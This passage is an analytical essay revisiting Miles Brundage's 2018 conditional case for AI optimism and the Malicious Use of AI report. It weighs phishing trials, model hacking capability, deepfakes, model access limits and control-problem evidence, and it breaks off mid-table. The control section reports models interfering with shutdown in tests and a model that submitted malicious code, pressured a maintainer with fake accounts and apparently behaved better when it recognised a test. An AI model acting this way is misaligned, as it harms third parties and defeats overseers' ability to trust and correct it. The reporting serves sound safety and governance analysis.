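# Miles Brundage's 2018 case for conditional optimism about AI, and how it fared

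## The 2018 study and the argument of Brundage's chapter

Miles Brundage's *Scaling Up Humanity* is a seven-page chapter on what humanity stands to gain from artificial intelligence (AI) in the long run. It appeared in March 2018 in the European Parliament's *Should we fear artificial intelligence?*, a collection of four opinion pieces by authors from different disciplines. Brundage, a technology policy researcher, argues that AI could improve human life enormously if people solve certain technical, ethical and political problems, a position he calls conditional optimism. He does not argue that people will solve them, and he asks readers not to take the chapter as a prediction.

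### The workshop in Brussels

The study grew out of a workshop debate on whether optimism about AI makes sense. The European Parliament's Science and Technology Options Assessment panel (STOA), which advises members on new technologies, held the workshop in Brussels on 19 October 2017 at the request of María Teresa Giménez Barbat, a Spanish member. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker opened it with a lecture on progress in general. Boucher and Lawrie (2017), in *Is it rational to be optimistic about artificial intelligence?*, report that he argued from long-run measures of human well-being that humanity is making progress and has every reason for optimism.

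Four panellists, including Brundage, then took up the narrower question of AI. He was a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied humanity's long-term prospects, and still working on a doctorate at Arizona State University, according to the notes to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Episode #35* (2018), a podcast interview about his argument. After the workshop, all four refined their positions into papers. Boucher (2018) explains in *New collection asks if we should fear artificial intelligence* that STOA left them free to argue in their own way.

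The chapters of *¿Debemos temer a la inteligencia artificial?* (Bentley, Brundage and colleagues, 2018), the study's Spanish edition, reach very different conclusions. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, argues that runaway superintelligence is fiction, because every gain in machine intelligence requires a new challenge, a purpose-built structure and extensive testing. Olle Häggström, a statistician at Chalmers University in Sweden, thinks machines that clearly surpass people might arrive within decades, or centuries, or never, and that the danger is plausible enough to work on now. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at Mainz, asks the European Union for a global charter on AI, a ban on research into offensive autonomous weapons on EU territory, and a ban on research that risks creating conscious machines.

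Pinker wrote no chapter, but Häggström (2017) reports in *The AI meeting in Brussels last week* that Pinker thought it a mistake to discuss an AI catastrophe in public, partly because people already worried about nuclear war and the climate might give up on the future. Häggström was Pinker's opponent in the debate, so his summary is hardly neutral. Pinker proposed that we simply not build machines with dangerous goals. Häggström replied that this misses the difficulty, because a sufficiently capable machine would tend to protect itself from being switched off so that it could pursue its goal, whatever that goal was.

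Pinker and Bentley were optimistic about superintelligence because they saw no serious danger in it. Brundage takes the danger seriously, and his conditions for optimism account for it, so a reader could agree with both his chapter and everything in Häggström's.

### The argument, step by step

Brundage begins by noting that experts disagree widely about both when human-level AI might arrive and whether it would do good or harm. The risks had already received much attention, but there had been "little systematic discussion of the precise ways in which AI might be beneficial", and he set out to provide some.

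Brundage first asks which features of AI could make its effects so large. Anyone can copy a program and run the copies on faster machines, but tasks that call for intelligence have mostly required people, who can't be copied. AI can perform such tasks and be copied like other software. His modest example is machine translation, where a single system serves millions of users at once.

Two more properties make AI more consequential. People can in principle give a powerful AI system almost any goal, a point Brundage takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. AI can also exceed human performance. It had already done so at Go and in some image-processing tasks, and in the long run it might do so in intelligent decision-making generally. The result would be many fast, competent systems working towards almost any goal people choose.

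Nothing in this favours good ends over bad ones. Brundage himself describes the free choice of goals as a source of both risk and opportunity, and he turns next to the conditions for success. There are five, if one separates the items he runs together:

- People keep malicious use in check, meaning the use of AI with the intention of compromising the security of people, groups or a society. His account of the conditions gives this one sentence, which cites "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", a report he had led and published the month before.
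- People avoid unintended harm, such as algorithmic bias.
- Researchers solve the control problem. They learn to make AI systems pursue the goals we want, without the systems causing harm as they learn, misreading what people ask of them or resisting human control.
- No person or group gains undue power and wealth through AI.
- Developers stay out of races in which each neglects safety to get ahead of the others.

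Brundage suggests that the control problem may matter most. He thinks the limited systems of 2018 are unlikely to do anything as extreme as evading a shutdown, but he treats solving the problem as essential before much more powerful systems can benefit society.

For the rest of the chapter, Brundage assumes that people have overcome all of these difficulties and asks how good the result could be. He spends most of his pages on three benefits: task expedition (AI gets things done much faster), improved coordination (AI helps people and states make agreements and keep them) and a leisure society (everyone lives well without having to work). He speaks of a new Renaissance and argues that together these benefits could produce a prosperous civilization that spreads into space, because AI could speed up the development of space technology.

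The closing pages are more guarded than that phrase suggests. Brundage writes that nobody can say with confidence that humans will survive to enjoy such a world. If they survive, they might live under a worldwide authoritarian state that automates both surveillance and the crushing of dissent. Countries might fight over their relative shares and lose sight of much larger gains open to all. People might deploy a system that seems to reflect their values and find, much later, that culture has stagnated. Brundage concludes that he knows of no reason why the political difficulties should be insurmountable.

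### What the claim commits him to

A conditional claim is easy to misread as a forecast, and some arithmetic shows the difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a very good outcome has a 90% chance if the conditions hold, and that the conditions have a 30% chance of holding. Suppose also that things have a 5% chance of turning out very well even if the conditions fail. The overall chance of a very good outcome is then

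0.9 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.305,

or roughly 30%. Now raise the chance that the conditions hold to 80% and leave the rest alone. The overall chance climbs to 73%. Both people accept the same conditional, with the same 90% in it, yet one of them expects things to fall short of very good and the other is fairly hopeful. Brundage's argument does not settle which of them is right, because he gives no estimate of the 30% or the 80%.

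The number of conditions also matters. If each of the five had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance of all five holding would be only about 33%. The conditions are surely not independent (a race, for example, makes it harder to take the control problem slowly), so the figure only illustrates the arithmetic. Still, someone can be fairly confident about each condition and have little confidence that all five will hold.

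Even the 90% is more than Brundage offers. He writes only that AI *could* have a very positive effect if humanity gets past the difficulties, and adds that he sees no insurmountable obstacle. That addition matters because a promise that depends on impossible conditions would be worth nothing.

The condition is easy to overlook. In her foreword to the volume by Bentley and colleagues, Giménez Barbat first presents as notable the idea that AI *will* bring about a society of well-being. She mentions only in the next sentence, where she turns to Brundage, that a series of conditions must all be met first.

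Some years later, we can check whether people are meeting the conditions and whether the three benefits have begun to appear. We can also test Brundage's working hypothesis that AI is necessary for each benefit by looking for other ways to achieve it. He concedes that politics alone might produce a leisure society without advanced AI, though at a lower standard of living. "Necessary" must therefore mean necessary for something close to the full benefit.

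The link between the conditions and the final outcome cannot yet be tested, because nobody has built AI as powerful as Brundage has in mind with all five conditions in place. If a condition fails, the good outcome becomes less likely, but this does not refute his claim about what would happen if all five were met. Direct evidence against that claim would be a world in which people met the conditions and AI still brought them little benefit. Early benefits that arrive before the control problem is solved do not contradict him either, since his conditions apply to long-term benefits.

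### Is it trivial?

A sceptic could object, with some justification, that Brundage's argument amounts to very little, since AI obviously goes well if nothing goes wrong with it. His conclusion depends on people avoiding many bad outcomes, and the more outcomes a writer rules out in advance, the closer the conclusion comes to being true by definition.

But avoiding harm does not guarantee a benefit. People could escape all five dangers and end up with only slightly better translation software. The argument also needs an account of how an enormous gain would come about, which the three benefits provide. A reader can grant every condition and still dispute those benefits, so the argument is not a tautology. For example, the outline of the Philosophical Disquisitions interview includes the downsides of speeding tasks up, such as mismatches of speed, and the question of whether a leisure society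 would really be utopian.

Brundage is also arguing against people who think AI is so risky that humanity should avoid developing it. If AI is necessary for long-term prosperity on the scale he describes, giving it up would mean losing that prosperity, and he tries to show in the chapter how great the loss might be.

How far this should move the opponent depends on numbers that Brundage leaves out. Someone who gives the conditions a 30% chance, and expects extinction if they fail, can admit that forgoing powerful AI would be a very great loss and still want to forgo it. The argument has even less force against delay. Postponing powerful AI until researchers have solved the control problem would be a real loss to those who die waiting, but it would keep the long-term benefits within reach. Supporters of delay could even cite Brundage, since he makes those benefits depend on solving the problem.

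A more awkward problem, to my reader's eye at least as awkward as triviality, concerns the order of events.

Brundage counts better coordination among AI's benefits and suggests that AI could help states negotiate agreements against its own malicious use. But his account of the benefits assumes that people have already dealt with malicious use and races. If AI helps with coordination only after these problems are solved, it cannot help solve them. This difficulty would be avoided if weaker systems could help states reach agreements before dangerous systems exist. Whether they can is an empirical question that the chapter leaves open.

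### Häggström's rational optimism

Häggström's chapter in the same volume tries to defend optimism in a different way. He at first considered "rational optimism" a contradiction in terms, because he regarded both optimism and pessimism as biased distortions of the evidence, but on reflection he accepted one version of it. *On optimism and pessimism standing at the brink of the great AI breakthrough* (Häggström, 2024) repeats the definition in English. It combines "an epistemically well-calibrated view of the future and its uncertainties" with an acceptance that the future is open and a working assumption that today's actions may affect the chances of a good one. He admits that the assumption could be false, since the world might be too chaotic for anyone to tell which actions help.

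Häggström's definition concerns how a person should hold beliefs and act on them, and it would suit someone who thinks the odds of a good outcome are poor. Brundage describes what we could gain if certain conditions are met. The two views are reasonably compatible, because Häggström's working assumption is in effect that the chance of meeting those conditions depends partly on what we do.

In the 2024 essay, Häggström distinguishes our ability to solve the technical problem of aligning AI with human values from our ability to decide together not to build an AI that might wipe us out. He thinks pessimism about the technical problem does fairly little to make it harder, but pessimism about collective restraint can be self-fulfilling, since a company or country that expects its rivals to race has less reason to hold back. If he is right, the probability in the arithmetic above for Brundage's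 condition about races depends partly on what the competitors believe about it.

### The forecasts Brundage did make

Brundage also made real predictions in these years. On 4 January 2017 he posted a list of AI forecasts on his website, most for the end of that year and each with a level of confidence. Exactly a year later, he graded them himself in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018).

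One of Brundage's forecasts concerned a standard test in which a learning system plays some fifty Atari video games, scored on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is the level of a professional games tester. He gave an 80% chance that the best median score would be between 300 and 500. The best system reached 434, and he counted the forecast as correct, though he noted that this system had used far more computing power than earlier ones. The best score he knew of from a system with resources comparable to the earlier ones was 223. He had also given a 70% chance of clearly superhuman play at *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game that was especially hard for machines, but no system achieved that reliably.

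He graded the whole list with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between each stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. Brundage got 0.22, slightly better than chance. His published sum has twelve terms, although he marked only eleven forecasts true or false. The extra term matches a sub-forecast he had said he would leave out, and without it the score is 0.21.

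Seven of the eleven forecasts came true. All four misses overestimated short-term progress, although Brundage pointed out that some of his forecasts had no upper limit and so could not have been wrong by underestimating it. The results made him less confident in his own forecasts and in other people's.

Nobody could grade *Scaling Up Humanity* in this way, because it has no deadlines, thresholds or percentages. The closest it comes to a forecast is saying that machines will probably be able to do all human jobs at some point, and Brundage expressly declines to say when. In the January 2017 post, he had noted that most of his forecasts were about technical matters and that the social impact of AI was "also ripe for well-grounded forecasting". The chapter is almost entirely about social impact, but he wrote it for a purpose other than forecasting.

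## Malicious use: the forecast behind the chapter and what followed

Brundage's one sentence on malicious use, in his chapter in the volume by Bentley and colleagues, rests on a report he had led, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. In that report, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) describe malicious uses at length and expect them to grow. The chapter gives us nothing to check, so we have to start from the report to find out whether people are meeting the chapter's condition on malicious use.

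### A forecast with a five-year horizon

The report came out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in February 2017, eight months before the Brussels debate. Brundage chaired the workshop with Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), and specialists in cybersecurity, drones and counterterrorism took part. The report has 26 authors. One of them, Dario Amodei, was then at OpenAI and now heads Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

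*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) covers only deliberate attacks, including attacks on AI systems themselves, and leaves out accidents, mass unemployment and races between developers. It is also limited to technology that already existed, at least as a demonstration, or was plausible within five years, meaning by February 2023. CSER's *How to respond to the potential malicious uses of artificial intelligence?* (2019) repeats the five-year figure. But Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a co-author of the 2018 report, spoke of "the next five to 10 years" in Insurance Journal's *Experts Warn on Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which would extend the period to as late as 2028.

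The report presented its scenarios as illustrations and warned that some might still be technically impossible in five years. Its forecast was also conditional, covering the attacks people were likely to see soon "if adequate defenses are not developed". This reverses the chapter's conditional optimism by warning of growing harm if people don't solve the problems. If good defences had kept attacks rare, that would not have refuted the warning.

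### Why cheap intelligence should help attackers

Brundage and colleagues start from a few properties of AI. They call a system efficient if, once trained, it does a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and scalable if adding computing power or copies lets it do the task many more times. AI also spreads quickly, because other researchers can often reproduce a new algorithm within days or weeks. In the chapter, Brundage bases his hopes on much the same ability to copy competence.

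The authors infer from these properties that existing threats will expand, with more people able to carry out a given attack, more often and against more targets. They also expect new threats. Some will involve tasks that no human can do, such as steering every drone in a large swarm, and others will exploit weaknesses in the AI systems that defenders install. They expect the typical attack to become more effective, better targeted and harder to trace to the attacker, who can stay further from the victim.

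Their main example is spear phishing, which means deceiving someone with a message tailored to that person. Ordinary phishing is cheap and rarely works. Spear phishing works far better, but somebody has to choose the victim, study the victim's contacts and write something plausible. Suppose an attacker has $10,000 to spend, with these invented costs and success rates:

| Method | Cost per message | Success rate | Messages | Victims | Cost per victim |
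|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Generic | $0.01 | 0.01% | 1,000,000 | 100 | $100 |
| Tailored by hand | $50 | 10% | 200 | 20 | $500 |
| Tailored by AI | $0.50 | 8% | 20,000 | 1,600 | $6.25 |

Without AI, the attacker must choose between a million bad messages and two hundred good ones. AI removes most of that trade-off, though its messages in this example are slightly worse than the handmade ones.

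The last column also shows why the set of targets grows. An attack pays only if the average victim yields more than the cost per victim. At $500, the attacker has to look for fairly rich people or valuable passwords, while at $6.25 almost anyone is a profitable target.

Defenders can undo much of this. If a new filter stops 95% of the AI-tailored messages, the attacker gets 80 victims at $125 each. The attacker would then do better with generic messages, if those still get through as before. So the argument depends on how well defenders use the same technology.

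### Phishing in trials and in practice

In 2018, Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, though they noted that investigators might have trouble telling AI from human labour or simple automation. The known cases were experiments. Researchers at the security firm ZeroFox, for instance, had built a system that wrote tailored tweets, which got many people to click on a link.

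By February 2023, writing a deceptive message cost almost nothing. *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (2023) includes a fake password warning to an associate at a law firm, which the language model GPT-3 wrote in about two seconds for less than a cent. But the prompt supplied the recipient's job and the pretext, so the model did none of the research that makes spear phishing expensive.

People were also still better at writing phishing emails. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), a trial from a few months after the deadline, compared emails by the newer model GPT-4 with emails that people designed by hand using rules for exploiting mental shortcuts. Between 30% and 44% of recipients clicked the link in the GPT-4 emails, against 69–79% for the handmade ones and 19–28% for generic phishing. Emails that combined GPT-4 with the rules got 43–81%.

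A year later, AI phishing emails had caught up with those written by human experts. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), researchers divided 101 participants into four groups. The click rate was 12% for arbitrary phishing emails, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails and 56% for AI emails with some human help. The researchers' tool also automated the labor-intensive work of gathering information about each target and compiling a personal "vulnerability profile". An AI system in one of the 2018 scenarios compiles a similar profile of a woman called Jackie, infers that she likes model trains and baits her with an advertisement for a train set.

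The sample is small, however, with about 25 people in each group if the groups were roughly equal. The margin of error on a 54% click rate is then roughly 20 percentage points either way. The trial shows convincingly that tailored AI emails beat arbitrary ones, but it can't show that AI and experts are equally good. Between the two trials, the AI click rate rose from 30–44% to 54%, while the rate for human-written emails fell from 69–79% to 54%. The emails and participants differed, so some of the apparent catching up may come from a weaker human benchmark. The click rates also don't measure how often phishing leads to theft, since a click is only the first step.

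In the 2024 trial, Claude 3.5 Sonnet also detected well over 90% of the phishing emails, including some that had looked harmless to people, with few false alarms. Its value to defenders depends on whether email providers use such filters and whether attackers learn to get past them.

Documented attacks came later than the trials. In 2025, the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of the evidence, still treated AI cyber risk as largely hypothetical, as foxphilip points out in *5 Takes on Mythos*. The 2026 edition describes real incidents, including semi-autonomous attacks by state-level actors. A Korean lawyer, 이 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까*, recounts a case that Google disclosed in September 2026, in which an intruder in a cloud system used AI to plan, build and run a mass theft of login details in under six hours.

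*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* was right about the direction of digital attacks but somewhat early. By the paper's own deadline, the technology to produce cheap, convincing text existed, which is strictly enough for a forecast about "plausible" technology. But public examples of the attacks it expected "soon" were still hard to find. Such attacks had been documented by December 2026.

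### Finding and exploiting software flaws

Brundage and colleagues also expected AI to speed up finding software flaws and writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of those flaws. AI hacking tools were still limited in 2018. In a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, programs attacked one another while defending themselves, and the winner then did poorly against human experts. Brundage and colleagues thought such tools might eventually outdo people, "though perhaps not for some time".

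It took about eight years for a model to get close. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human direction. Britain's AI Security Institute tested it on simulated multi-step attacks and reported a significant improvement over earlier models in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

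*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, separates finding flaws from exploiting them. Epoch combined about fifteen tests, most of which measured exploit writing, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The uncertainty is wide, from three to thirteen months, but even three months is a real jump.

The evidence is less clear for finding flaws. After Mythos Preview's release, the number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organizations rose to 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was also giving out up to $100 million in credits for such searches, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid for the search. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

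Nearly all of this work was defensive, because Anthropic had at first restricted access to selected organizations. A 2018 scenario about an invented piece of ransomware, "WannaLaugh", begins the same way, with large companies and governments using AI to find flaws in their own systems. A year or two later, criminals adopt the methods and target older phones and household devices that nobody has updated. The first half of that scenario is now well documented. We can't tell from Mythos Preview whether the second half will follow, because it shows what attackers could do with such a model but not how many will get one.

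### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, possibly the largest financial theft ever. The details only partly fit the catastrophe forecast in the 2018 paper *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) gives the exchange's account of the attack. In June, an engineer downloaded a compromised developer tool he had found through a search engine. Binance noticed and replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September, they approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job, in the name of a fake company. After several interviews, including a video call with the supposed chief executive, he downloaded a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October, the attackers used his computer and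 one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over two more developers' machines. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the system that approves transfers, and emptied the first five wallets of one currency within four minutes.

Ori Segal, who runs a security company, says in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the new element was on the victim's side. "The new thing here is not that the attacker had AI," he said. Apart from the step on 20 October, he saw only classic methods, none of which, he said, required a model.

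If Segal is right, the theft is poor evidence that AI helps thieves. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" described chatbots that would win a victim's trust in long conversations and perhaps one day pose as a person on video. The fake recruiters did something very similar, but nothing in the public account suggests that they were software. The theft fits the paper's forecast of attacks on AI systems better, because Binance had installed an AI tool with access to other people's machines, which gave attackers one more way in. The match is still loose. The paper mostly discussed technical weaknesses of AI, such as inputs that make a system misread an image, and Binance's account does not explain whether the attackers tricked the tool or merely used it as an employee would.

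The theft also wasn't especially hard to attribute. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* that the FBI and the US Secret Service named a North Korean hacking group within days. North Korea denies the accusation. One case can't settle whether AI makes attribution harder in general, especially when the attackers may have used so little of it.

### Fake videos and political persuasion

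In politics, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) predicted realistic fake videos of leaders, disinformation tailored to individual voters, and cheaper surveillance of dissidents. It also predicted that people would be harder to secure against manipulation than computers against hacking. The technology for such videos was already emerging in late 2017, when Reddit users began sharing "deepfakes", pornographic videos with other people's faces swapped in.

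Fake statements by leaders appeared, as predicted. The best-known early example came within the five-year forecast period, in March 2022, when a video circulated in which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, seemed to tell his soldiers to surrender. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received phone calls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the state's primary.

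Neither fake appears to have had its intended result. Ukraine's army fought on, and Biden won the primary. This is weak evidence that they were harmless, since a fake could influence some people without changing the outcome. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare people who encountered a fake with similar people who did not. Counting the deepfakes in circulation would not measure it, because a thousand videos that nobody believes may matter less than one that many people believe.

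"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" cautioned that it was unclear how far political bots had shaped public opinion. It added that good forgeries could also help liars by letting a politician dismiss a genuine recording as a fake, a harm that a count of fakes would not include.

### Drones and biology

The forecasts about physical attacks are harder to score, because much of what the authors feared was already happening without AI. Groups such as Islamic State and Hamas had used human-piloted drones in attacks before 2018. In August 2018, six months after the report, cheap drones carrying explosives blew up near a parade in Caracas where Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, was speaking. AI had no obvious part in the attack.

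"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" added the prospect of autonomous attacks. It describes one person launching many self-directed drones and, in one scenario, a cleaning robot that recognizes a finance minister's face and explodes beside her. A drone attack supports this part of the forecast only if software did work that would otherwise have needed a pilot or a spotter. Counts of drone attacks seldom separate out such attacks, and they would have risen anyway as drones got cheaper, which the report acknowledges as a separate cause.

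"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" is organized around digital, physical and political security and has no section on biological weapons. Biology appears mostly as a field to learn from, for example through its debates over whether to publish dangerous research. Brundage and his coauthors did warn that AI could give unskilled people abilities that used to take expertise. That warning applies to biological weapons, but their example was a self-aiming rifle. They seem to have foreseen how AI might help an unskilled attacker, but not how prominent the worry about biological weapons would become.

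The best direct test of the worry so far is reassuring, within limits. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. But a trial of that size can miss a modest effect, and the mid-2025 models it tested are old by December 2026.

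### More misuse, or just more use?

The report's broadest forecast is that attempts at malicious use will increase as AI use in general increases. Brundage and colleagues did not think AI was special in this respect. Criminals and authoritarian governments also use electricity and computer networks, because at some point using a general-purpose technology becomes easier than avoiding it.

This forecast has come true, but it was a safe one, because misuse grows with total use even if the malicious share and the danger of each use stay the same. If one use in a thousand is malicious and total use grows from 1 million to 10 million, malicious uses grow from 1,000 to 10,000. To judge the chapter's condition, we need to know whether the malicious share is rising and whether each malicious use does more damage than before.

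The phishing trials are evidence about the damage, since they suggest that automated messages were more persuasive in 2024 than in 2023. The hacking tests suggest that exploits improved too. Neither measures the share of use that is malicious. Measuring that would require AI companies to publish figures for malicious use and total use, counted the same way each year. Those figures would still leave out people who run downloaded models on their own machines, where no company can monitor them.

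Counts of reported incidents are a poor substitute, because the fraction of incidents that gets reported changes too. Suppose outsiders notice 5% of the 1,000 malicious uses in the example, and later, when everyone is looking for AI, 15% of the 10,000. Reports would rise thirtyfold, from 50 to 1,500, although misuse grew only tenfold and the malicious share of all uses stayed the same.

The Binance theft shows how such counts can become inflated. On 30 October, one day after the theft, *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026) presented it as a sign of a coming wave of AI hacking. On 2 November, 이 admitted that nobody had confirmed any use of AI but thought it likely, given how well protected the exchange was supposed to be. Binance did not publish its findings until 3 November. A list of AI attacks compiled from the first week's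 coverage would probably have included the theft, and for the wrong reason.

Other cases are never listed. A well-written phishing email doesn't show that a model wrote it, and victims may prefer to keep quiet. In The Jerusalem Post, Segal gives the example of an employee who ran a fake recruiter's coding test on a company laptop and can't report it without admitting to having looked for another job.

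## Governance and control: how far the other conditions have been met

Nobody can count malicious uses reliably, but we can see what companies and governments have done to prepare for them and for the other dangers on Brundage's list. In his chapter, Brundage names the conditions but proposes almost no ways to meet them; the proposals are in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

### Preparing early

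In that 2018 report, Brundage and colleagues made four recommendations:

- Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers to investigate and prevent malicious uses.
- AI researchers should take seriously that their work is dual-use (usable for both beneficial and harmful ends), and should warn the people concerned when they foresee a harmful application.
- The field should borrow methods from areas with more experience of such problems, especially computer security. One example was red teaming, in which experts attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.
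- More kinds of people should join the discussion, including civil society, businesses and the general public.

The first three are now fairly common at the leading companies and in some governments. Britain's AI Security Institute tests new models, for instance, and Brundage writes in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* (2024) that his own teams started OpenAI's external red teaming. It is hard to say how much of this the 2018 report caused, since companies had their own reasons to look for weaknesses.

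Progress on the fourth condition is harder to see. In his dissertation, *Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage (2019) found that people working on AI governance had understood inclusion too narrowly. He warned that without wider participation, foresight tools might help entrench power.

Anticipatory governance is the scholarly term for preparing rules and institutions before a technology does harm. Guston (2014), in *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'*, defines it as a capacity, spread through society, "to manage emerging knowledge-based technologies while such management is still possible". Guston chaired Brundage's dissertation committee, but Brundage's own framework is responsible research and innovation, and he treats anticipatory governance as one of its forerunners. Under his framework, researchers should anticipate consequences, question their own assumptions,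 include the people affected and change course when they learn something. Brundage thought the AI field was weak in all four areas.

Early action, while management is still possible, has to be taken with little evidence of what needs managing. Brundage and colleagues recognized this problem in 2018. They asked whether it was too early to assess the risks of AI papers before publication, and they wanted policymakers to avoid measures that would slow research without a matching benefit.

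### Limits on access to powerful models

Their one forecast about governance was that developers and regulators would impose more and more limits on access to powerful AI, or on its malicious use, as the dangers became more obvious. They doubted that such limits would work completely, because some people would not comply and well-funded attackers could steal the code.

An early test came within a year. In February 2019, OpenAI, which Brundage had just joined, announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote coherent paragraphs, but held back the larger versions for fear that people would use them for fake news, impersonation and spam. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, describe how the company then released four versions over nine months, from 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to 1.5 billion.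 Meanwhile, OpenAI watched online forums, where people discussed misusing GPT-2, but it saw no sign that they were writing code to do it. There was less such discussion by mid-May.

Perhaps the delay gave everyone time to prepare, but it seems more likely that GPT-2 was too weak to interest criminals. Solaiman and colleagues report that it still needed a lot of human supervision to produce reliably convincing messages. They also admit that their monitoring could have missed skilled groups, such as those working for states. In any case, OpenAI could not have kept the model to itself for long. Students elsewhere replicated it, and one group published its version. Brundage notes that when OpenAI released the largest model, somebody built it into a free online tool in less than an hour.

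Anthropic went further in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company offered the model to eleven large partners and more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and the company was adding about 150 organizations. This looks very much like an arrangement Brundage and colleagues suggested studying in 2018, in which trusted organizations would share offensive security research among themselves to find vulnerabilities.

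The restriction soon loosened, and it now limits what people may do with such a model more than who may use it. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for three tiers of access with less blocking.

All of this applies only to the customers of companies that choose to impose limits. Anyone can download an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters the developer has published, and run it where the developer cannot monitor its use. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese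 open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the owner of the coding tool Cursor, have used the models for tasks such as customer assistance and coding. Adoption by legitimate businesses does not show how many criminals use these models, but criminals can download them just as easily.

Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Its index combines many abilities, so the lag in hacking may be longer or shorter. If that lag is also about four months, holding a model back gives defenders a short head start, which helps only if they use it to fix vulnerabilities.

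The 2018 forecast was right that developers would impose limits, and the doubts about those limits were right too. It put less emphasis on the possibility that capable developers would go on giving their models away legally, as they have. The House committee regards this practice as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. It also complains that the United States has no competitive open-weight model and recommends building one, which might well put more downloadable models into circulation.

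### The control problem

Brundage thought the AI systems of 2018 were unlikely to evade being switched off. Researchers have since found some models interfering with shutdown mechanisms in artificial tests.

The *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, considered whether this makes current models dangerous. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which its models pursue goals that their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a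 higher risk.

METR's reason matters more for Brundage's condition than its verdict does. The condition concerns systems far more powerful than today's, and a safety argument that relies on limited abilities weakens as models become more capable.

In a test by the AI Security Institute in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted. It then replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, although it often said such an attack would be harmful when researchers asked it separately. Misunderstanding, one of the failures Brundage listed, is therefore an unlikely explanation.

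The institute had switched off the safeguards against hacking and left internet access on, so the test does not show how often ordinary customers would see such behaviour. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested. This makes the improvement less reassuring, because a model that behaves well when it recognizes a test might behave worse when it doesn't. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". On this evidence, the condition that Brundage thought might matter most remains unmet.

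### Races, pauses and promises

In September 2026, an OpenAI research model gained limited access to the internet, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Axios had reported that OpenAI also paused some of its reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, for two weeks in August.

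OpenAI stopped work for eleven days in the middle of fierce competition, which is mildly encouraging for Brundage's condition about races. But the pause was short, and OpenAI alone decided when to end it.

How much more companies could do depends on what sort of race they are in. In his dissertation, Brundage asks whether it resembles a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, two standard situations in game theory. Suppose one company values the four possible outcomes as follows, with invented numbers:

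| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Company is careful | 4 | 0 |
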